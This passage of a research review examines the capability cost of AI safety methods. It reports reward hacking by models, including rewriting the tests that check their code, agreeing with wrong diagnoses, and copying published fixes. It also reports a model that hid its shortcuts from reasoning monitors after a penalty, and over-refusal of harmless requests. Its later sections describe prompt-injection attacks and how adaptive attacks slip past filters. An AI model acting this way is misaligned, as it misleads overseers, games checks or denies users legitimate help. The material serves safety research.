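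Low-rank updates did much worse in Sun and colleagues' comparison, lowering instruction following by 13 points. When the team trained a Llama model in two stages, low-rank updates cut its score from 67 to 17. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory may explain this. In a simplified linear model, they showed that changing more directions than the safety task needs does less harm if the skill to be preserved is spread over many directions. They believe reasoning is spread this way but instruction following is not. Low-rank safety training no longer helped when they tried it on an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

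The choice of directions matters as well as their number. LoRA normally starts from random ones. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, started from directions that differed between safe and unsafe answers. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's tangled internal signals into features that people can often interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B, they reported:

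| Training method | Safe answers | Average on four capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8% | 33.9% |
| Low-rank, random start | 92.0% | 65.2% |
| Low-rank, chosen start | 99.2% | 67.0% |

The gap between ordinary and low-rank training was much smaller in two Gemma models, at 4 points with a random start. Choosing the directions mainly improved safety.

### Steering around other skills

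The last row of Sun and colleagues' table is their own method, which removes the part of each safety update that would affect other skills. Before each update, training computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights changes the loss fastest. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient for safety and others for small sets of general examples. If *g* is the safety gradient and *u* is a general skill's gradient, scaled to length 1, the new update is:

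*g′ = g − (g · u)u*

The dot product *g* · *u* measures how far the safety update points along the skill's direction. After the subtraction, the update is perpendicular to that direction, so a small step leaves the skill unchanged to first order. Because the directions shift as the weights change, the method recalculates them every few steps.

Sun and colleagues used two reference directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with a couple of hundred examples for each. The model kept most of its safety gain and nearly all of its ability to follow instructions and recall facts, but not its ability to cope with adversarial wording, where it scored almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Neither direction seems to have covered that skill, so the method protects only the skills a developer thinks to include. It also lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes,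 though mixing in general data took over 4 hours.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. The method allows only changes *Δ* to a layer's weights *W* for which *ΔK* = 0, where *K* holds the layer's inputs for a collection of general text. Then (*W* + *Δ*)*K* = *WK*, so the layer's outputs for that text stay the same. According to Young, this method reduced performance by less than 1% on most benchmarks but by up to 2.67% in maths and coding.

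### Safety lessons in the model's own words

If forgetting depends on how far a model moves from its usual answers, developers can reduce it by changing the training examples instead of the training method. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked a reasoning model to restate each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the result. The model rewrote the reasoning and the final answer separately. The researchers kept the original text if the rewrite was too long or if the model commented on the task instead of doing it.

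They tested this on s1.1 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The reasoning score is an average of four benchmarks, which differ slightly between the two models, and the safety score is an average of three.

| Model and training data | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| 7B, original short refusals | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| 7B, rewritten refusals | 48.7% | 96.3% |
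| 32B, before safety training | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| 32B, original short refusals | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| 32B, rewritten refusals | 60.1% | 93.9% |

Rewriting the training examples recovered about three-quarters of the smaller model's loss and three-fifths of the larger one's, but lowered safety by about 3 points, mostly in resistance to jailbreaks. With 600 training examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were. Rewriting also kept the trained model's answers to maths questions closer to the original model's.

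This is good evidence that unfamiliar data cause much of the damage, although rewriting may have changed more than the style. The original refusals came with a single brief thought, which a reasoning model could easily have lengthened when restating it. The benefit also depended on the dataset. Rewriting STAR-1, whose examples already contained careful reasoning, improved the reasoning score by only 3.4 points.

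Xie and colleagues got their best result by combining rewritten data with low-rank updates. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its original reasoning score. With the same settings, low-rank training on the original refusals had no effect on safety. Perhaps such light training can teach a model only responses that are close to those it would already give.

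The models seem to need very little safety training. Training on ten of the original refusals raised the safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, but it also made the model refuse too much. On a test of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, the model had answered every one before this training and answered only about half afterwards. Training on 1,000 examples gave nearly the same result. This over-refusal would not show up on any of the reasoning benchmarks.

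### Combining the remedies

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. After a warm-up on 100 written examples, the model learns from its own answers by reinforcement learning. The training tasks are a mix of harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and problems in maths, coding and general subjects. A program can check the final answer to a maths problem or run the code. The safety rewards are less objective because they come from another language model. It scores whether the reasoning identifies the danger, whether the text is harmless, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether it offers useful advice.

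The method also projects the safety updates, but it takes account of the sign. If *gₛ* is the safety gradient and *gᵣ* the reasoning gradient, the corrected update is:

*gₛ′ = gₛ − min(0, gₛ · gᵣ) gᵣ / |gᵣ|²*

If the two gradients agree, their dot product is positive, so the minimum is zero and the safety update does not change. If they conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of the update. In the example with cos *α* = 0.3, this method keeps the improvement that would be lost by always removing the overlap.

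The researchers tested it on three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The general score averages five benchmarks in maths, coding and knowledge:

| Model size | Safety before → after | General score before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% → 82.7% | 45.9% → 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0% → 92.8% | 65.5% → 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% → 94.3% | 73.4% → 73.8% |

(The paper prints 65.8% for the largest model's safety before training, but the eight scores behind that average give 60.8%.)

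These are small changes in capability for very large gains in safety. Some losses don't show in the averages, such as 6 points on one of the 7-billion-parameter model's coding tests and 3 points on the largest model's knowledge test. When the researchers trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score on the same kind of knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The paper's theorem covers only the first-order part of the safety tax, so a second-order loss can still build up over many steps, even though the paper describes the tax as effectively eliminated.

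The models also practised maths and coding during safety training, so their small gains are not evidence that safety training improved reasoning. A cleaner baseline would be the same models after only that practice. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough to protect their skills. A standard version that rewarded only safe answers lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's general score to 61.8%. Leaving the projection out of the full method lowered the model's score on a maths test from 93.1% to 90.6%. Leaving out the general problems lowered it by the same amount and harmed coding more, so practising those problems was at least as important as the projection.

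The clearest remaining drawback was over-refusal. Across three sets of harmless requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%. It would have risen to 47.7% without the harmless requests in its training data.

### Teaching safety earlier

All of these methods add safety to a model that has already learned its other skills. Developers can also include safety-relevant text in pretraining, so that the model learns both together. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers generated millions of documents, including invented news articles, research papers and stories, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These made up about 1% of one model's training text. For a second model, they used the same amount of text about AI systems behaving badly,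 and for a third, they filtered out most discussion of AI.

They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios and asked it to choose between two actions. One action was always a tempting form of misconduct, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios related to the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
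| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| With documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The effect carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered, and adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect also lasted through post-training, which was the same for all the models and included ordinary safety examples. When the researchers then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had read about good behaviour.

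Teaching safety early did not prevent the loss entirely. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability benchmarks, and the model trained on the good examples throughout averaged 45%. Most of the difference came from two tests of simple science and everyday physical reasoning, on which the second model scored 11 points lower each. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of this may be chance. Other researchers had also tuned the ordinary training text to raise scores on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might have lowered them.

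The documents can be added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them in the last 1% of training before post-training, the model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. It averaged 47% on the capability benchmarks, 2 points below the ordinary model, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 6 points. Adding the documents late also takes far less compute, because a developer can start from an existing model and train it a little longer.

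These results come from a small model answering two-option questions, and a capable agent may behave differently over a long task. The documents covered deception and power-seeking, not refusing to help with weapons or fraud. A developer would still need post-training to teach those refusals, and that training can cause forgetting.

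## Alignment methods that made models more capable

The remedies in the last section brought the alignment tax close to zero at best. Some alignment researchers hope for methods that make it negative. In 2024 they set out the case roughly as follows:

1. Companies will keep building more capable AI, because there is too much money at stake for them to stop.
2. They will therefore resist safety methods that hold them back and adopt ones that help them, even if they care little about safety.
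3. Methods that help them already exist. All the leading companies use RLHF, which made GPT-4 both more useful and less willing to help with dangerous requests than the pretrained model underneath it.
4. Researchers can probably find better ones, so they should look for them.

The first two premises are about incentives, and the third is about how methods affect models. Critics mostly attacked the third, replying that a method which helps with both goals may be a capability method labeled as an alignment method. If a company told its RLHF raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably be just as capable and would refuse fewer requests.

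The critics also give the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. The agent becomes more capable by checking whether the action will work. Also checking whether the action is ethical makes the agent safer but slightly slower, so the ethical check has a small positive tax even though the method as a whole improves the agent.

The objection amounts to splitting the total gain in two:

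*total gain = (score with both parts − score with helpfulness only) + (score with helpfulness only − score with neither)*

Safety training accounts only for the difference between a model trained for both helpfulness and safety and one trained only for helpfulness. Suppose a pretrained model scores 50, a version trained only for helpfulness scores 72, and a version trained for both scores 70. The third version scores 20 points higher than the pretrained model, but safety training lowered its score by 2.

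Advocates answered that some methods have no separate safety part, because whatever makes the model safer also makes it more capable. They put RLHF in this group, but that is hard to defend because a company can use RLHF without training for harmlessness. Process supervision is a better candidate than RLHF. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* includes it in a list of 14 research areas that might serve both goals.

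Critics also pointed out that even if alignment methods make today's models more capable, that would not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, and advocates agreed.

### Rewarding each step

Process supervision gives a model feedback on every step of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer and so can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step* and claimed that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it makes a model both safer and more capable.

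"Let's Verify Step by Step" used a model based on GPT-4 to write many solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. People then marked the steps of each solution as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the chance that each step is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying the chances together. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, while nine at 99% and one at 30% give 0.27. They trained a second reward model only on whether each solution's final answer was right.

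To test the reward models, the researchers had each one pick the best of many solutions to a new problem, and then checked the answer. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. They also tried recent exam questions that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions to each. The majority vote in this table takes the most common final answer:

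| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition maths) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the kind of feedback. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, and the process model's were mostly convincing but wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process-supervised model replaced the human graders. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, changing only the kind of feedback. Process supervision performed better at every training set size.

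This is the right control for capability, and it shows that the gain came from marking the steps. Marking the steps probably helped because most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is more informative than learning only that it failed.

There is much less evidence that process supervision improves safety. Lightman and colleagues measured correct answers and argued on theoretical grounds that process supervision should be safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and so gives a model less chance to exploit a flawed measure of success. They cite an earlier study by Uesato and colleagues in which process supervision made correct answers less likely to rest on wrong reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues did not use their reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiment could not show whether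 it would learn to exploit them. A better test would train two models by reinforcement learning on the same problems, one with process feedback and one with outcome feedback, and then measure how often each succeeds and how often it cheats when it can.

The comparison also leaves out the cost of the labels. A program can check the answer to a MATH problem for almost nothing, whereas 800,000 human judgements are expensive. In the terms of Leike, one of the paper's authors, process supervision had a negative performance tax (it improved performance) and a positive development tax (it cost more to develop).

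Researchers soon tried to replace the human markers. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that produce step labels automatically. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to finish the solution several times from a given step and count how often the answer is right. This is cheaper than human marking, but it undercuts the safety argument because a step now earns a good mark if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it.

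Step-level reward models also typically fail on maths harder than the problems they were trained on, according to a finding cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, mainly by rewarding final answers that a program could check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that this approach is attractive because a learned judge of steps needs step labels and can be gamed, and checking outcomes by program had removed that weakness for final answers.

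The negative alignment tax found in 2023 was measured against a baseline that later improved. A company that insisted on human-approved steps today might well end up with a less capable model, although measuring the difference would take the same paired training runs.

### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

Feedback on reasoning can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model, are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

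During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like a large improvement in safety to anyone who judged the model by its stated reasoning. But features associated with cheating became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

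In a comparable run that served as Google's control, the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise, because training on an exploitable reward could have done so without any penalty.

OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' written reasoning, and gave evidence that this had not made them harder to monitor. The nonprofit Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical and warns that such accidents can make a model look better aligned than it is.

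*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, reported that basing part of a model's reward on a monitor's reading of its reasoning could produce agents that were both more capable and more aligned, but only with a small amount of optimisation against the monitor.

### Deliberative alignment and safe completions

OpenAI has also used reasoning for safety by teaching models to think about its rules before they answer. It calls this deliberative alignment and used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, outline the first stage:

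1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the safety policy that covers it, and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Have another model, which can also see the policy, throw out the unsafe answers.
3. Remove the policy from the request and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted.

Reinforcement learning then refines the result. In 2024, OpenAI reported that models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Advocates of a negative tax took o1's safety scores as support for process supervision, but OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. The older models in OpenAI's comparison had their own safety training and were also weaker reasoners. Whatever its safety training, a better reasoner may more easily tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*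 (2026) examines whether such reasoning determines whether a model refuses.

Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, build on this method. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request, and this makes it sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details of setting off a firework compound from a distance. When they phrased the question as a technical calculation, it answered in full. When they phrased it a little more suspiciously, it refused to give the same information. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. One model scores the answer's helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, *s*, and the reward is their product:

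*r = h × s*

With invented scores for a risky question, the incentive looks like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed, borderline instructions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General guidance without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its remaining mistakes were less severe, and its answers were more helpful. A comparison of o3 and GPT-5 gave similar results, but those models differ in many other ways.

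The controlled pair is good evidence that the new method beats refusal training. Both versions had the same amount of safety training, so comparing them can't show how much capability either method loses relative to no safety training. In the invented example of the office agent, such a comparison would measure the 7-point gain over the older method but not the 3-point loss against the unprotected model.

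The helpfulness score also counts only safe answers, including refusals. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives three dangerous answers that would score 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, two safe answers that score 4, and five refusals that score 1. Its average is 2.5 over all ten answers but 1.9 over the seven safe ones. OpenAI has a good reason not to give credit for dangerous help, but this makes the score a poor measure of how useful the model is to users. A licensed fireworks technician would have found o3's full answer more useful than GPT-5's, which left out the numbers and referred to published standards.

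The gain in helpfulness probably came from the part of the reward for helpfulness, since refusal training rewards a model for refusing correctly. OpenAI also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour, allowing models to give general information in cases where they previously had to refuse. If the refusal-trained version learned the stricter policy, some of the gain came from the policy change. To separate these effects, OpenAI could train one version on the same requests for helpfulness alone and give another refusal training under the new policy.

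### Fixing reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the task. A model that hacks its reward isn't learning what its developers wanted, so fixing this should improve both safety and capability. The best test is to train models with and without the fix, then compare their success at the real task with the loophole closed.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it three tasks, each with a loophole:

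- In coding, it could replace the tests that checked its program.
- In medical chat, it could earn part of the reward by agreeing with the patient's own wrong diagnosis.
- In writing biographies, it could invent facts to add detail.

The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and compared each fix with three baselines: the model before this training, the model trained with the loophole open, and the model trained with the loophole closed.

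On the coding task, the researchers first penalised the model whenever a monitor detected cheating. They tried two monitors, a larger language model that read the answers and a small classifier that read the model's internal signals. Neither worked well, and most runs still ended in cheating. With the language model as monitor, real coding success finished only slightly above its level before training, and far below the level reached with the loophole closed. With the classifier, it finished slightly below its level before training.

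Real monitors make the same mistakes repeatedly, and the model learns to exploit them. This mattered more than the monitors' accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real ones. When a monitor makes random mistakes but is right 90% of the time, cheating earns an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earns about 1.25, so training favors honest attempts. Including easier problems in the training also reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts then succeeded more often. In some cases, better-designed monitors brought cheating on the other two tasks back to its level before training.

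Closing the loophole therefore improved capability more than penalising its use did. The fix itself caused the gain, because the training was otherwise the same. But the critics' objection applies most strongly here, since any company that wants working code would close the loophole whether or not it cared about safety. Closing it still has a safety benefit because, as Wong and colleagues note, models that learn simple hacks can go on to more serious ones.

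Developers of larger models do much the same. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes coding agents that looked up the published fix in a project's version history instead of working it out, so the team deleted the history and leftover copies of the code. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a dedicated agent searched the training environments for exploits. The team repaired each weakness and reran the agent until it found no more.

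Such repairs can be mistaken for an alignment tax. The agents in *Maco-RL* also copied fixes during benchmark tests, which inflated their scores. Closing the leak lowers the score, even though the model is as capable as before. A developer can avoid this mistake by testing the old and new models in the same repaired environment.

General training in good values does not replace these repairs. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules or values, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes. The model was then evaluated on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that it could pass only by cheating. The earlier training had not prevented it from learning to cheat.

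*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Whether this makes them more capable depends on what they do instead of cheating, since a model could just give up more often.

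## Defences for AI agents, measured with and without attacks

A prompt injection can make an AI agent act against its user, and it often stops the agent from finishing its work. Researchers can therefore measure both a defence's drawbacks and part of its benefit by counting completed tasks. This is harder for safety classifiers that stop users from misusing a model, because blocking misuse doesn't help anyone complete a task.

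### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts and gave agents 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. They also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with the attacker's goals for the same setting gives 629 attack cases. In each case, the attacker's instructions are in material the agent has to read for its task. A program checks the state of the accounts afterwards. The researchers did not use a language model as judge because instructions that fool the agent might fool the judge too.

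They report three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. Attack success is the share of attack cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

They tested four defences on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models:

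| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text with special symbols | 72.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Detector that stops the agent | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |

(The 57.7% may be a misprint. By the paper's definitions, the last two columns can't add up to more than 100%, and another of its tables gives 47.7% for undefended GPT-4o.)

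Three of the four defences raised benign utility. This surprised Debenedetti and colleagues, who suggested that the defences put more emphasis on the user's original instructions. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the best-performing defence, which repeats the user's request after every tool call and so makes the agent less likely to lose track of a long task. If the explanation is right, repeating the request would be useful even to a company with no interest in security, and the negative tax is partly due to the undefended agent having room for improvement.

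The two smaller gains could be due to chance. The paper gives margins of error of 3 to 4 points, which would be about right for 629 independent cases, but the cases include only 97 different user tasks. With 97, the margin for the undefended agent is about 9 points. The 16-point gain from repeating the request exceeds even this wider margin. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), which counts the results of AgentDojo's published runs again, reports a rise from 67.1% to 82.9%, with an interval of 73.7% to 90.8% around the second figure.

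The detector stopped the agent from completing more than a quarter of all tasks, because it raised too many false alarms and each alarm ended the run. Correct alarms also ended the run, so during attacks the agent completed fewer tasks with the detector than with no defence.

With the tool filter, the agent picks the tools that the task needs before it reads anything from outside, and gives up the rest. An agent that only has to summarise email then can't send any. The filter fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the tools for the task are also enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of cases.

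None of the defences stopped attacks from disrupting ordinary work. Attacks lowered the share of tasks completed by 17 to 20 percentage points for the defended agents and by 19 for the undefended one. But the agent with the repeated request completed so many more tasks when not attacked that it did nearly as well under attack as the undefended agent did without one. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that this defence would hold against an attacker who had planned for it.

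### Defences that restore utility

A defence can help an agent complete more tasks under attack by removing the planted text and letting the agent continue. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads them. With no defence, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 64.3% of its tasks under attack, and 54.5% of attacks succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the guard, the agent completed 76.4% of its tasks, and attack success fell to 0.1%.

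The result depended heavily on which model acted as the guard. When the older GPT-3.5 did, it wrongly flagged 11% of harmless material, and utility under attack fell to 51.4%. The choice of agent also seems to matter. The tool filter had slightly helped GPT-4o in AgentDojo, but it left the GPT-4.1 agent with only 18.8% utility under attack.

PromptArmor's main comparison reports utility under attack but not benign utility, so it could miss a drop in utility when there is no attack. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) found such a drop with GPT-4o, because PromptArmor sometimes deleted harmless content. *CommandSans* (2025), which also cleans the text an agent reads, reports both measures. With this defence, GPT-4o's benign utility rose from 69.1% to 74.2% (five more tasks out of 97), and its utility under attack rose from 46.9% to 63.0%. Attack success fell from 34.7%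 to 5.8%.

Training the agent's own model can help too. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted models to follow their system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes, even when later text conflicts with them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 150,000 examples and tested it on AgentDojo's easiest tasks:

| Version | Utility under attack (95% interval) | Attack success (95% interval) |
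|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.85% (20.6–29.7) | 4.24% (2.4–6.7) |
| Fine-tuned | 31.82% (27.0–37.0) | 0.91% (0.3–2.4) |
| Also trained on pairs of good and bad answers | 28.18% (23.3–33.3) | 0% |

The utility intervals overlap, so the 7-point gain is uncertain. The fall in attack success is somewhat more certain, although the percentages correspond to only 14 successful attacks before training and 3 after. The original rate was low, perhaps because a model this weak often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

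Mu and colleagues counted a user's task as done even if the attack also succeeded, and they did not report benign utility. Their training data included tens of thousands of examples of using tools and following instructions, but only about 12,500 of prompt injection. The tool-use examples may well explain the extra completed tasks. Training another copy of the model without the injection examples would show how much those examples raised or lowered task completion.

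### The same defences on other tasks

A defence that barely reduces an agent's capability on one benchmark may reduce it greatly on another. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on three of AgentDojo's four settings, and nine of the ten on *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and daily life. It also replaced AgentDojo's fixed attack with an adaptive one, in which a language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds and receives only the text's success rate after each round.

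These are some results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The last column compares the fixed attack with the adapted one on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Benign utility, AgentDojo | Benign utility, AgentDyn | Attack success, fixed → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 46.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% |
| PIGuard (deletes suspicious sentences) | 43.9% | 25.0% | 0% → 28.0% |
| DataFilter (a trained model deletes injected instructions) | 64.9% | 41.7% | 12.6% → 33.4% |
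| Progent (limits tools to what the request needs) | 63.2% | 6.7% | 8.2% → 7.7% |
| DRIFT (checks each action against a plan) | 49.1% | 18.3% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
| ROPE (blocks sensitive details that came from outside text) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 6.4% → 4.4% |

Progent is the clearest example of a defence that reduced capability far more on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo. On AgentDojo it lost two tasks out of 57. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of 60 tasks without it and 4 with it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 22 to 1. Progent writes its rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. This is probably much harder when the request doesn't make clear what the agent will have to do. The tool filter had the same weakness.

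Gemini 2.5 Flash completed far fewer tasks with PIGuard on both benchmarks. Its completion rate fell from 63.2% to 33.3% on AgentDojo and from 36.7% to 5.0% on AgentDyn, a much larger proportional drop. Ma and colleagues explain that such filters delete harmless text that the agent needs. PIGuard had appeared perfectly secure against the fixed attack, but the adapted attack got past it by making the planted text read like ordinary information instead of a command.

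The user's request affects how well a filter protects the agent. When users specified everything in the request, 17% of adapted attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded. When they left even the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list", 54% did, although that group has only 24 cases. People delegate this way to save work, so a company can't avoid the problem simply by asking for precise instructions.

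Ma and colleagues ran each test once, so differences of a few points mean little. ROPE did well on both benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to 25.0% with ROPE. Several researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE.

The benefit of repeating the user's request may not carry over either. In AgentDyn's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 61.7% of tasks with no defence and 58.3% with the request repeated. The drop is only two tasks, but GPT-4o gained 16 points from the same defence on AgentDojo. A newer model may lose track of its instructions less often, so a reminder would help it less.

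### When a defence pays for itself

In the earlier example of the office agent, the new method broke even when attackers reached about one task in eighteen. To find this point for any defence, let *L* be the benign utility it loses, *G* the utility it gains under attack, and *q* the share of tasks that come under attack. The defence gains *G* on a share *q* of tasks and loses *L* on the rest, so it raises the number of completed tasks if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. Rearranging gives:

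*q > L / (L + G)*

Suppose a defence lowers an agent's score by 5 points when there is no attack and raises it by 15 when there is one. The defence raises the average score if more than 5/20, or 25%, of tasks come under attack. Most companies would expect attacks less often than that, so judging by average score alone, they would do without the defence.

But this treats a hijacked task as merely unfinished. Let *D* be the fall in attack success and *H* the harm from one successful attack, measured in completed tasks. Each attacked task then brings an extra benefit of *D* × *H*:

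*q > L / (L + G + D × H)*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same defence cuts attack success by 40 percentage points and that each successful attack does as much harm as 100 completed tasks do good. The threshold is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15 + 40), about 0.12%, or one task in 800. Nearly all of the benefit now comes from the harm avoided rather than from the gain in completed tasks.

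By the formula, repeating the request on AgentDojo is worthwhile even without attacks, because its *L* is negative. PIGuard isn't worthwhile if only completed tasks count, because it also lowered GPT-4o-mini's utility under the adapted attack, from 41.4% to 34.4%. If each successful attack does as much harm as failing 100 tasks, PIGuard becomes worthwhile once about 0.9% of tasks are attacked.

The same filter is much less worthwhile on a model that already resists injections. Without a defence, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out only 1.8% of the adapted attacks. PIGuard reduced this to 0.8% but cut benign utility from 70.2% to 47.4%. The threshold rises from 0.9% of tasks to about 21%, though this second figure is rough because the fall in attack success amounts to only four attacks.

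Benchmarks can't supply *q* or *H*, so a company has to estimate both for its own product. An agent that reads only the company's own files will meet fewer attacks than one that browses the web, and a stolen payment does more harm than an unwanted calendar entry. The answer can differ by a factor of hundreds between products.

### Defence training that backfires

The calculation assumes that a defence at least reduces attack success. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that training a model to resist attacks can make an agent less safe than it was before the training.

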